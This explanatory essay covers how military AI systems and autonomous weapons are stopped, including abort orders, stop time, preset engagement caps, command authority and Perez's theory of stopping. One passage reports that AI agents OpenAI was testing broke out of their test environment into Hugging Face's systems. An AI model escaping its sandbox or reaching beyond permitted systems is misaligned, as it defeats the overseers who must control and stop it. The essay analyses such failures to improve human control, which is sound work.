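# Who can shut down a military AI system, how the stop command is secured, and how it fails under time pressure

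## What it means to stop a military AI system

Armed forces use software to find targets, to rank them for attack and, in some weapons, to carry out the attack without anyone approving it first. A stop order is any command meant to halt such a system, or one of its attacks, once it is running. Militaries have several ways to halt a system, and they halt different things, although the popular term for the device behind the command, "kill switch", implies one button with one effect. For example, an order that keeps a missile battery from firing again may not stop a missile already in flight.

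### The systems

The systems longest in service are defensive weapons that fire automatically. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based battery against aircraft and missiles, and the US Navy's Aegis, which does similar work for ships, both date from the 1980s. Each has an automatic mode for raids too large for a crew to handle target by target. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, tells their history in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), which he wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation. A newer example is Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor drone that destroys Russian drones in mid-air. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, it does not need a person to approve each intercept.

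Autonomous attack weapons search for their own targets. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s flew to where an enemy ship was expected to be and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A later American design, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles of ground for missile launchers and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets.

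Decision-support systems recommend or rank targets or actions for people to decide on, and do not fire weapons themselves. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, or about one every 50 seconds if spread evenly over the week. Ukrainian personnel validate the targets and allocate the munitions.

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. (An engagement is one attack on one target, from selection to effect.) A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy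 tanks, but not every tank of a given model. The distinction does not depend on whether anyone can still call off the attack. A missile that homes by itself on a ship an officer selected is semi-autonomous, but it may be impossible to recall.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually classify military AI systems by a person's role in each attack. With a human "in the loop", the system applies force only after a person authorises it. With a human "on the loop", the system selects and attacks targets by itself while a person supervises and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", no one authorises or supervises the attack.

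If the person does nothing, perhaps because of injury, overload or a dead radio, a system with a human in the loop does not attack, but one with a human on the loop goes ahead with the attack. Because a supervisor's silence then counts as consent, much depends on stop time, the interval from the first fault to the moment the system is halted.

These labels describe how a system is used more than the system itself. Patriot and Aegis can both revert quickly to human control, and Work notes in the CNAS paper that this matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. Decision-support software keeps a person in the loop by design, since that person can stop an attack by withholding approval. At one target every fifty seconds, however, approval may become a reflex that no longer works as a stop, even though a person is still formally in the loop. The article in The Cipher Brief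 warns of exhausted analysts who "rubber-stamp" what the software recommends.

### Six ways to stop

| Stopping act | What stops | What goes on | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the next shot | Further launches | Weapons in flight, tracking, neighbouring units | Yes, at once |
| Aborting a weapon in flight | That one attack | The launcher and every other weapon | Seldom; the weapon is usually spent |
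| Switching off the autonomous mode | Attacks the machine starts by itself | Sensors, manual firing, weapons in flight | Yes, by switching it back on |
| Shutting down the whole system | Sensing, tracking and firing | Released weapons that no longer need it | Yes, after a restart |
| Destroying the system | Everything on board | Released weapons, other units, copies of the software | No |
| Withdrawing a service or model it depends on | Whatever needed that service | The hardware, and orders people already gave on its output | Yes, if whoever holds the service agrees |

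Gunners have even more precise terms for the first of these acts. "Cease loading" suspends only the insertion of new rounds, and "check firing" temporarily halts the firing itself.

Aborting a weapon in flight is the hardest kind of stop to engineer, because the weapon needs a way to receive the order and enough remaining flight time to act on it. This difficulty was one reason Defense Department leaders never fielded the LOCAAS munition. Under US policy, a weapon that cannot finish its engagement within the time its commander intended must break off or ask an operator before continuing. A data link would have solved the problem for LOCAAS, Work writes, but it would have added cost and opened new vulnerabilities. The leaders also worried that the risk of unintended attacks grew with the area and duration of the search.

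Some munitions leave hardly any time to abort an attack. The American CBU-105 is a dispenser that glides over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small "skeets", each of which finds and attacks its own vehicle within seconds. Some participants in the debate hold that meaningful human control requires the ability to deactivate a weapon at every step of an attack. Work objects that this rule would require 40 operators, one to watch each skeet. One person could in principle disarm all 40 with a single order, but Work is right that there would be only seconds to send it. He is also right that a strict rule might drive commanders back to unguided bombs, which are less precise and cannot be recalled either. Neither point rules out a stop before the dispenser releases the skeets, and Work himself accepts human checkpoints at intermediate steps where they are feasible and valuable.

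The choice between switching off the autonomous mode and shutting the system down depends on where the fault lies. In an early Patriot battery, one engagement control station, the only crewed post during the air battle, controlled up to eight launching stations by radio. Shutting it down would stop all of them from firing. Switching to manual fire lets the battery keep defending, and is the better remedy if the automatic target selection has gone wrong. But if the radar picture is wrong, the crew will be firing manually at the same mistaken tracks.

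People mostly destroy a system when they have no other way left to stop it. If users cannot control a mine after laying it, they may only be able to stop it by removing it or blowing it up, unless its makers gave it a timer.

A provider can stop an AI system remotely by withdrawing the service it depends on, but this often affects more than the intended target. The Israeli legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) describes a civilian case in *The Law of Stop*. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending on July 1, after the company had trained a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had prompted the order. The stop was reversible, but it took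 nineteen days to reverse fully and affected far more people than the order covered. A military planning tool built on either model would have stopped working even if the tool itself had no fault.

With software, it also matters where the stop is applied. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Perez's account, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it out but could not tell where it came from. OpenAI took another four days to establish that the agents were its own. Blocking the intrusion was different from stopping the agents, and Perez draws the general lesson that where many parties share control, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. A targeting program that runs at several headquarters would have the same problem.

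### An interceptor already in flight

Suppose a battery in automatic mode has launched a missile at an aircraft, and the crew learns ten seconds before impact (an illustrative figure) that the aircraft is friendly. The crew needs to abort the missile in flight. Withholding the next shot or switching off automatic mode would spare the pilot a second missile but would not stop the first, and neither would destroying the launcher.

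Air-defence doctrine has separate orders for the two situations. In NATO terminology, "cease engagement" directs a unit to stop the firing sequence against a designated target, but missiles already in flight continue to intercept. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing that also requires the crew to prevent missiles in flight from intercepting, if technically possible. In ordinary speech, both would be orders to cease fire. If an officer orders "cease engagement" but means "hold fire", a missile already in flight could destroy the aircraft even though the crew followed the order correctly.

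The proviso "if technically possible" matters because a missile's design determines whether it can be stopped after launch. An early Patriot battery guided its missile to the intercept and armed the proximity fuse, which sets off the warhead near the target, so the people on the ground kept some control over the missile in flight. A fire-and-forget missile homes independently, and a hold-fire order cannot reach it unless its designers gave it a receiver. Shutting down the whole battery is an uncertain substitute for that order. It would cut off a missile that relies on guidance from the ground, but what the missile then does depends on its safe state, the condition its designers chose for it to enter when stopped.

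### Capacity, authority and reason

The crew in that example had a way to reach the missile (if the design allowed it), the authority to use it, and a reason to do so, which was the news that the aircraft was friendly. People often have only some of these. A technician standing beside the generator has the capacity to stop a battery but no authority to do so. A commander at a distant headquarters may have stop authority, the recognised right to give a stop order that others must carry out, but no working link to send it over. A reason to stop is the hardest to secure, because many faults look like normal operation. When a battery engages a track labelled "hostile", its crew sees much the same screen whether the label is right or wrong.

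Perez builds his theory of stopping from similar parts: what people can interrupt, who may stop what, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. Military documents tend to deal with one part at a time. Under a principle it calls "governable", the Department of Defense undertakes to engineer AI with the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The principle covers the ability to stop a system but not who decides that its behaviour is unintended. U.S. Air Force doctrine deals with authority by letting air-defence commanders delegate the use of three tools, including fire control orders, down to the tactical level. Work's proposed principles touch on justification by requiring commanders to take "appropriate action" on evidence that a weapon is operating contrary to expected performance or the law of war. He does not specify how much evidence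 is needed or whether the action has to be a stop.

Perez used two language models from different laboratories to classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol he had fixed in advance. In roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, the analysis found no stop. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the missing part was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions by itself. Weapons belong to the latter group, which suggests examining their engineering before the rules that govern them. The eighty percent figure may overstate how often a stop is missing, because a system halted in time may cause no harm and never enter a collection of harmful incidents.

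### Missed stops and false stops

Even a simple stop can fail in two ways, which Perez illustrates with the red button beside an escalator. Early on February 27, 2026, at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, a man fell at the foot of an escalator and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, though any of them had the capacity and authority to do so. A transit employee finally pressed it, and the man died ten days later. The opposite failure is to press the button without cause, which can throw riders off their feet.

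A missed stop occurs when a military AI system should have been halted but was not, or was halted too late. A false stop occurs when a system is halted although it was working properly and was needed. The Department of Defense accounts for false stops in its definition of minimising failure, which means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission. The definition expressly excludes "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

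A monitor that halts suspicious engagements will miss fewer faulty ones if it is set more cautiously, but it will also halt more sound ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 engagements, 10 are faulty. On a cautious setting, the monitor halts 9 of the faulty engagements and 5 percent of the 990 sound ones, which makes 1 missed stop and about 50 false stops. On a relaxed setting, it halts 6 of the faulty engagements and 1 percent of the sound ones, which makes 4 missed stops and about 10 false stops. The cautious setting prevents 3 missed stops but adds about 40 false ones, so it is better if a missed stop does more than about 13 times the harm of a false stop.

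On a quiet day with airliners overhead, stopping an air-defence system unnecessarily causes a delay, while failing to stop it when needed could bring down an aircraft full of passengers. In a mass drone attack, each unnecessary stop may let a warhead through. The article in The Cipher Brief makes this case for Octopus, arguing that requiring human approval for every intercept could lead to more deaths, civilian and military, than it prevented. The argument holds if nearly everything in the sky is hostile, but a battery's crew cannot always know that.

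Better evidence about what the system is doing can reduce both the risk of stopping it wrongly and the risk of failing to stop it in time. Most other design choices reduce one risk but increase the other. Giving more people the authority to stop the system makes a timely stop more likely, but also increases the chance of a mistaken one. A two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together before the command takes effect, guards against rash stops but delays urgent ones. An enemy could also forge a stop order, causing a false stop at a moment of the enemy's choosing.

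## How long a stop takes

Stop time, the interval from fault to halt, has five parts. Someone has to notice the fault, decide to stop the system, and authenticate the order by proving that it comes from a person authorized to give it and that nobody has altered or replayed it. The order then has to reach the system and take effect. A two-person rule adds however long the second person takes to act.

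Take an illustrative air-defence battery. Its crew needs 20 seconds to notice a fault, 15 to decide and 10 to authenticate the order, which takes 2 seconds to arrive and 3 to take effect. The stop time is 50 seconds. If the faulty battery engages a wrong target every 10 seconds, it engages five before it halts. As a rule of thumb:

harm before the halt ≈ rate of wrongful engagements × stop time

The rate includes only wrongful engagements. If four of the battery's five shots were at real attackers, it would engage one wrong target in the same 50 seconds.

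| Change to the example | Stop time | Wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 seconds | 5 |
| A link with no delay | 48 seconds | About 5 |
| No authentication | 40 seconds | 4 |
| The crew notices 10 seconds sooner | 40 seconds | 4 |
| A second keyholder, who adds 30 seconds | 80 seconds | 8 |
| A preset cap of two engagements | 50 seconds | 2 |

A faster link would hardly help, because transmission takes so little of the total time. Dropping authentication spares one target but makes it easier for an enemy to forge the order. A crew that notices ten seconds sooner also spares one target, without that risk. Requiring a second keyholder lets the battery engage three more targets, assuming the crew can reach that person at all. The cap in the battery's software makes it cease firing after two engagements until a person permits more. This holds the total at two even if the crew needs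 80 seconds or never notices anything.

### Damage potential

This reasoning comes from Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), another report for the Center for a New American Security. Scharre uses "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. That harm depends on how hazardous the task is (what the weapon carries and what it attacks), how long it takes to correct the failure, how fast the weapon engages targets, how much ammunition it has on board and how far it can travel.

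Ammunition limits how many targets a faulty weapon can attack, because if nobody stops it, it may keep firing until it runs out. If the battery in the example held 16 missiles, it would be empty after 160 seconds. Stopping it at 50 seconds would spare 11 targets, but three minutes would be too late to spare any.

The harm a fault can do depends on a person's role in each attack. With a human in the loop, a fault affects one engagement at a time, provided the person has enough information to recognise it. With a human on the loop, the harm grows with the time it takes to stop the system. With nobody supervising, only the end of the mission or running out of ammunition limits the harm. A supervisor often learns of a fault only from the first wrong shot, so a stop usually limits the damage but doesn't prevent all of it.

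To show how much the design matters, Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same seeker and targeting software to attack radars. Two of them are real, the American HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a specific radar chosen by its operator. The Harpy can stay up for more than two and a half hours, searching a wide area and diving on a radar when it finds one. If the software in both mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, a HARM could hit one only if it lay within the missile's narrow field of view during that short flight. A Harpy would have much longer to find one and a much wider area to search, and its operators might be unable to recall it. Each weapon could still hit only one wrong target, and the operators could decline to launch another.

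The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. A drone that must radio for approval before each strike is about as limited as the HARM. Without that requirement, it could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

This comparison shows how bad a failure could get but gives little evidence of how often failures happen. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. He worries more that identical weapons could fail together. Thousands of machines with the same software flaw might make the same mistake at the same time, which is very unlikely among thousands of soldiers. Ten batteries like the one in the example would engage 50 wrong targets in 50 seconds, even if a single stop order reached all ten at once.

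### Two runaway machines

On October 12, 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla, in South Africa's Northern Cape. All nine belonged to 10 Air Defence Artillery Regiment, according to the South African Department of Defence's *Defence on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports the account that the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament four days later. Eight twin-barrelled 35mm guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When it resumed, it swung all the way to the left and fired a burst down the line, killing the nine soldiers and injuring 15 other people.

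The length of the burst is uncertain. Lekota told parliament that one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. That is at least 120 rounds a second, which is hard to believe of a single 35mm barrel. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. The day after the accident, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that the gun had emptied two 250-round magazines while an officer tried and failed to stop it. No account describes anyone ending the burst. On either of the shorter figures, it was over before anyone could have noticed the fault, decided what to do and reached the controls.

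An army board of inquiry and the police both blamed a mechanical failure and ruled out software and human negligence. Lekota said that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disputed the finding on negligence. He told Engelbrecht that his information suggested the gun was missing its end-stops, which would have kept it from turning outside a set arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power. The two explanations are compatible, since the broken connection could have started the swing and the missing end-stops could have let it continue. Lekota also said that the crews had set all the guns to manual that day, so Lohatla is better evidence about speed than about autonomy.

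The fault could also have been noticed earlier. The inquiry's technical committee said a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The Sowetan (2007) reported that in late December a soldiers' union was still demanding that the armed forces withdraw similar weapons until independent experts had checked them. When a whole type of weapon shares a fault, the time taken to stop using it can be counted from another user's accident.

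Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had much more time to stop its runaway system. On August 1, 2012, while handling 212 small customer orders, its automated order router sent millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades, and the firm eventually lost over $460 million. That is roughly 1,500 trades and $170,000 in losses a second. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

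The router ran on eight servers. A technician had copied new software to seven of them and missed the eighth, which still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. When the new orders activated it on the eighth server, it kept trading because it could no longer detect that the orders had been filled.

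Knight could have noticed the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that identified the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. They spent most of the next 45 minutes working out what to do. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the same fault there.

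The technicians could have disconnected the router without finding the cause. If they had disconnected it after five minutes, Knight would have lost about $51 million, on the simplifying assumption that losses built up evenly. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Some systems stay dangerous after they are shut down. Scharre's example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where in 1979 the reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its core stayed hot and still needed cooling. The operators had to work out which valves were in the wrong position. They found one after eight minutes and another after two hours and 20 minutes. A missile launcher is more like Knight's router, because its crew can make it cease fire without knowing what went wrong. But if the launcher is under attack, ceasing fire is dangerous too.

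### The argument from machine speed

Some weapons act so quickly that a human stop can seem pointless. The argument goes like this:

1. The time available to defend against an incoming missile is shorter than the time a person needs to react.
2. A stop is useful only if it takes effect within that time.
3. A human stop on such a weapon therefore achieves nothing.

The first premise holds for a warship's last line of defence. Many navies use the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun, against missiles that get past a ship's other defences. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, writes that such weapons act when a threat is "seconds from impact" and that their automated responses are faster than human reactions. In January 2024 a Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a missile about a mile from the ship. The missile was fired by the Houthis, the armed movement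 that controls much of Yemen. It was about five seconds from the ship, based on the speed of about 1,100 kilometres an hour given by Tollast (2024) in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*.

Defence at longer range allows a little more time, and people do decide whether to fire. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US naval forces in the Middle East, told CBS in February 2024 that an anti-ship ballistic missile takes about 75 seconds from launch to impact. In remarks quoted by The Palestine Chronicle, he said this leaves a destroyer's captain 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot it down. Task & Purpose says the crew of another destroyer, USS Carney, had "literal seconds" to detect a missile and choose a response.

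People have also stopped a weapon that quickly. Scharre describes an incident in the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, in which the crew of an American F-15E were steering a bomb by remote control towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the bomb's camera became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer turned the bomb into an empty field. The stop took about nine seconds, but conditions were unusually good. One officer was watching one weapon, had the controls in hand, and did not need to authenticate an order or ask permission.

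A crew usually has less time to abort an interceptor. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives a flight time of 6 to 25 seconds for the Sea Sparrow, then NATO's standard missile for defending ships. A crew that needed 50 seconds to complete a stop, as in the example, could not stop a Sea Sparrow already in flight before it reached its target.

The second premise is much weaker. Cooper and Kunstmann describe how long a crew has to shoot down an attacker, which explains why navies let some weapons fire automatically. We cannot infer from those times how long a faulty weapon would keep firing. A stop that comes too late for one engagement can still prevent the next.

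Scharre compares a person who approves each engagement to a circuit breaker, because one error then cannot lead straight to many more. His example is the US Army's C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It finds and tracks incoming rounds by itself, but an operator confirms each target and presses a button before it fires. There is sometimes enough time, then, for a person to approve each engagement even against very fast threats.

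He makes a similar case about two friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in Iraq in 2003, nine days apart. Crews could halt the system after each mistake, and he thinks a version that nobody could halt might have shot down far more. That is plausible but speculative. The Army had also put the batteries on standby after the first shootdown to prevent a repeat, so halting them between engagements was not enough to prevent the second.

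A human stop helps only if it takes effect before the system would have stopped on its own. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, but disconnecting it after 45 minutes still helped because it would have kept losing money. The Lohatla gun fired far more slowly, but if its burst lasted two seconds or less, no stop order could have helped.

The argument from machine speed still holds in some cases. A stop between engagements comes too late for the crew of the first aircraft hit, and a battery that fires its whole magazine within a few seconds leaves no time for anyone to intervene. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* treats the same speed as a reason to keep people in the chain of decision, since friendly fire could otherwise spread faster than anyone could stop it. That works if a person has time to approve each shot; otherwise, people have to set the weapon's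 limits before it starts.

### Limits set in advance

With a preset cap, the harm done before a halt is either the cap or the rate of harm multiplied by the stop time, whichever is smaller. The cap works even if nobody notices a problem. Designers and commanders can limit the number of engagements, the area, the duration or the kind of target, and many weapons already have such limits. A Harpy can attack only once. A HARM's short flight limits how long it can search. The C-RAM automatically marks out a sector around each friendly aircraft and does not fire into it, and end-stops similarly limit where a gun on a firing range can fire.

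Work's paper for CNAS describes how the US military has restricted its autonomous weapons to particular classes of target and limited where and how long they search. The CAPTOR mine, which the Navy fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects underwater, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were, so Work considers the risk of a wrongful attack extremely low. However, while a limit on number or duration needs only a working counter or clock, a limit on the kind of target depends on the weapon recognising the target correctly, and recognition may be what has failed.

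An automatic cut-off at $2 million would probably have halted Knight's router within seconds. The firm built up positions worth about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or nearly $2.5 million a second on average. The account in which its staff saw the position growing had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading. A US rule already required brokers to have automatic controls on their trading, and Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

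The drawback of a cap is false stops. Suppose the battery in the example faces a real raid, and each time it reaches the cap, its crew needs 15 seconds to check the situation and permit two more engagements. The battery would carry out two engagements in 20 seconds and then wait 15, which cuts its rate from six engagements a minute to about three and a half.

Stopping is easier to accept in stock markets than in war. After the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes, American regulators introduced measures including automatic trading halts when prices fall too quickly. More than 1,000 of these halts took effect on a single day in August 2015. A trading halt applies to buyers and sellers alike, but in war, as Scharre points out, no referee can make both sides pause. An enemy will keep attacking while a battery waits for permission.

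Caps can also fail. The share counter in Knight's old function was a cap, and the firm accidentally disabled it seven years before anyone found out. Engineers therefore need to test a cap separately from the system it limits, and test it again whenever they change the software. Caps on individual units also add up across a force. Ten batteries with the same flaw and a cap of two each could still engage 20 wrong targets.

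A commander guarding an airport would set a lower cap than one expecting a mass raid. If a mass raid does target the airport, someone must be able to raise the cap within seconds, but that person could also raise it on a battery that is firing at airliners.

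## Who may order a stop, and who may restart the system

Armed forces have published detailed rules on who may fire an air-defence weapon, but much less on who may halt one that is firing at the wrong targets. An account of who may order a stop therefore has to start from the rules for firing.

### How commanders delegate the authority to fire

In an American operation, the joint force commander appoints an area air defence commander to run the defence against aircraft and missiles. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory paper, this officer has the authority to identify a track (one object on the radar picture), commit a weapon against it and engage it. The officer may pass these authorities down to regional or sector commanders, and the paper recommends delegating them to the lowest practical level. For example, a base commander may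 receive authority to use the base's short-range weapons inside a defined zone around the base.

The lowest practical level for engagement authority depends on how well people at each level can tell friend from enemy. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), if identification is difficult, the lowest tactical level with this authority may be the control and reporting centre, a radar and command post that directs fighters and missile batteries across a sector. A battery's crew would then need permission from outside the battery. The battery's commander may not control its fire either. Under the U.S. Army's air-defence manual, control of fires follows the joint commander's directives and delegated authorities, and the area air defence commander is often an Air Force officer.

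Commanders also set a weapons control status, a standing rule on what units may shoot at without asking again. The Army Study Guide, a study site for American soldiers, defines three:

| Status | Aircraft identified as friendly | Unidentified aircraft | Aircraft identified as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Do not fire | May fire | May fire |
| Weapons tight | Do not fire | Do not fire | May fire |
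| Weapons hold | Do not fire | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | Only in self-defence or on a formal order |

Changing the status from weapons free to weapons tight is a partial stop order. It protects aircraft that the system has failed to identify, but not a friendly aircraft that the system has wrongly labelled hostile. Weapons hold protects that aircraft too, except when a crew fires in self-defence. The U.S. Air Force treats self-defence as a right that every weapon control procedure preserves, so a crew that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile diving at its own radar could fire under any status. Preventing this requires disabling the launchers.

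A stop can also be narrower than a change of status. *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a US military standard for display symbols, includes markers for a hold fire or cease fire on a single track, which either the operator or the system can set. Another marker shows that an automatic engagement is on hold.

A commander can also control subordinates by veto instead of giving permission in advance. Subordinates act on their own judgement, keep the superior informed and carry on unless the superior forbids it. This is faster, but the superior's silence then counts as consent, as it does for a supervisor on the loop. The superior also needs enough time to check an action before vetoing it. If a crew reports an engagement 20 seconds before launch and the superior needs 30 seconds to check it (illustrative figures), the launch happens before the superior can decide whether to veto it.

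### What each level can see

The person with the authority to halt a battery is not always the one who can tell that it needs halting. A plausible division looks like this, though it varies between forces and systems:

| Person | Can halt | Well placed to notice | May not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console operator | One engagement, or the battery's launchers | A track that jumps, splits or flies like an airliner | Flight plans, other units' radar pictures |
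| Battery commander | The battery | Odd behaviour over several engagements | Whether other batteries see the same track |
| Sector control centre | Every battery in the sector | Radars that disagree, friendly flights due in the area | What one battery's software is doing |
| Area air defence commander | Every battery in the operation | The same fault at several sites | The details of any one track |
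| Pilot of the friendly aircraft | Nothing | That the aircraft is friendly | That a battery is about to fire |

An aircraft's pilot has the best evidence of its identity but no authority to order a stop. Identification systems, which let an aircraft answer a coded radio question, exist partly to give the weapon crew some of that evidence. The U.S. Air Force advises against making any one post the sole channel for identification, because if that post failed, everyone else would lack reliable identification. It also separates three questions that people often confuse: whether a track is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of aircraft it is, and what its intent is. An operator may have good evidence about the type while a distant commander has better evidence about intent.

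### Three ways to allocate the power to stop

Railways once gave almost everyone who worked near the track the power to stop a train. Perez describes the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, under which drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen carried detonators, small charges that exploded under a train's wheels. A driver who heard one had to stop, whoever had laid it, and could then proceed only with caution. The rule suited dangers that the nearest person would see first and that left no time to ask permission.

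Suppose that ten people around a battery can each stop it. Each has a 30 percent chance of noticing in time that it is firing wrongly, and a 1 percent chance of halting it by mistake during a night. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices the fault in time is 97 percent, and the chance of a false stop during the night is about 10 percent. Ten people watching the same screen do not judge independently, so the real gain would be smaller.

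If anyone can stop the system, some stops will be false, and some of those will be malicious. One British train operator counted 219 deliberate misuses of its alarms in a year. An enemy with one agent inside a battery could use such a stop to do far more harm than delaying a train. Giving everyone the authority also doesn't ensure that someone uses it, as the death on the escalator in Somerville showed. The transit agency afterwards ran a campaign that told riders to press the button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is a single case, but it suggests that people need to be told in advance that they have the authority.

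Allowing only the commander to order a stop avoids most of these problems. Batteries cover one another, and only someone who sees the whole defence can judge what gap a stop would open. The U.S. Air Force warns that splitting air-defence assets among several commanders makes them less effective and increases the risk of friendly fire. With a single commander, orders conflict only if that person changes their mind, and everyone knows afterwards who was responsible.

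Requiring a senior commander to approve a stop can delay it. In an account that the Air Force quotes, the historian Benjamin Lambeth describes how so many requests went up for approval during six months of major combat in Afghanistan that fast-moving targets sometimes escaped. Requests to stop would wait in the same queue as those requests to attack. The Air Force also worries that overly centralised rules teach people to hesitate until someone senior approves. And sometimes the commander is asleep, dead or out of contact. A standing order can pass stop authority to a deputy, but it has to state how long to wait for the commander to answer, since the wait adds to the stop time.

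A compromise is to let several levels order a stop, each over a different scope. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. On current British trains, a passenger's alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, where a halt could strand people in a tunnel, it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or go on to the next platform. The passenger's power depends on how dangerous a mistaken stop would be. On the same principle, a console operator could hold fire on one track, a battery commander could halt the battery, and only the sector could halt several batteries at once.

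Fault reporting works badly if operators get no response. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. When they saw no response, about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. An operator who reports a fault and gets no answer may also do something drastic, such as cutting the power to the whole battery.

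Several levels of command can also issue contradictory orders. One rule is that an order to stop holds until someone with restart authority lifts it. This seems right over an airport in peacetime, but in a mass raid it lets the most nervous person in the chain shut down the defence. In that case it may be better for a junior person's stop to lapse after a short period unless a superior confirms it, although a justified stop would also lapse if the superior were out of contact. Commanders have to choose between these rules before the fighting starts, because the crew will have no time to settle the question during it.

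Coalitions add people whom the commander cannot overrule. *AJP-3.3*, NATO's air doctrine, lists at the front the provisions that member states reject. France, for instance, declines to implement a provision that would let NATO's supreme commander in Europe directly task certain aircraft in nuclear operations. The reservation concerns orders to act, not orders to stop, but it shows that an allied commander has only the authority that each member has agreed to. A government that keeps a veto over its own battery could prevent a wrongful shot that the coalition commander would have allowed. It could also stop the battery from firing without telling the neighbours who depend on it. Partners could keep the veto and reduce that danger by agreeing that any country that uses it must tell the others at once.

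### Perez's theory of stopping

These arrangements settle only one of the four matters that Perez thinks any set of rules for stopping has to address. He calls it interruption authority, meaning who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection. Technical affordances are what people can physically interrupt, at which point, how quickly and with what harm to others. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a stop. Epistemic standing is whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one. A battery can have clear rules on triggers and none on standing. Its written orders might list "track flies at airliner speed in an air corridor" as a reason to hold fire, but an operator who reports seeing that will have no effect if only the commander's assessment counts.

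Perez also distinguishes four paradigms of stopping. The military counterparts in this table are illustrations and not his.

| Paradigm | Perez's example | What makes stopping hard | Possible military counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stop | Escalator | Someone has to press the button | A single gun at practice |
| Sequenced shutdown | Chemical plant | An abrupt halt can cause the accident it was meant to prevent | A battery under attack that must first hand over its sector |
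| Networked stop | Railway | Stopping one train changes what is safe for the others | Batteries that share tracks and cover one another |
| Agentic AI | Software agents that run across several companies' systems | Nobody controls every part, and the system may act against the stop | A targeting tool that runs at several headquarters on an outside company's model |

Perez accepts that the paradigms can overlap. A Patriot battery in a raid would need both a sequenced and a networked stop, and a button that only cuts its power would meet neither need.

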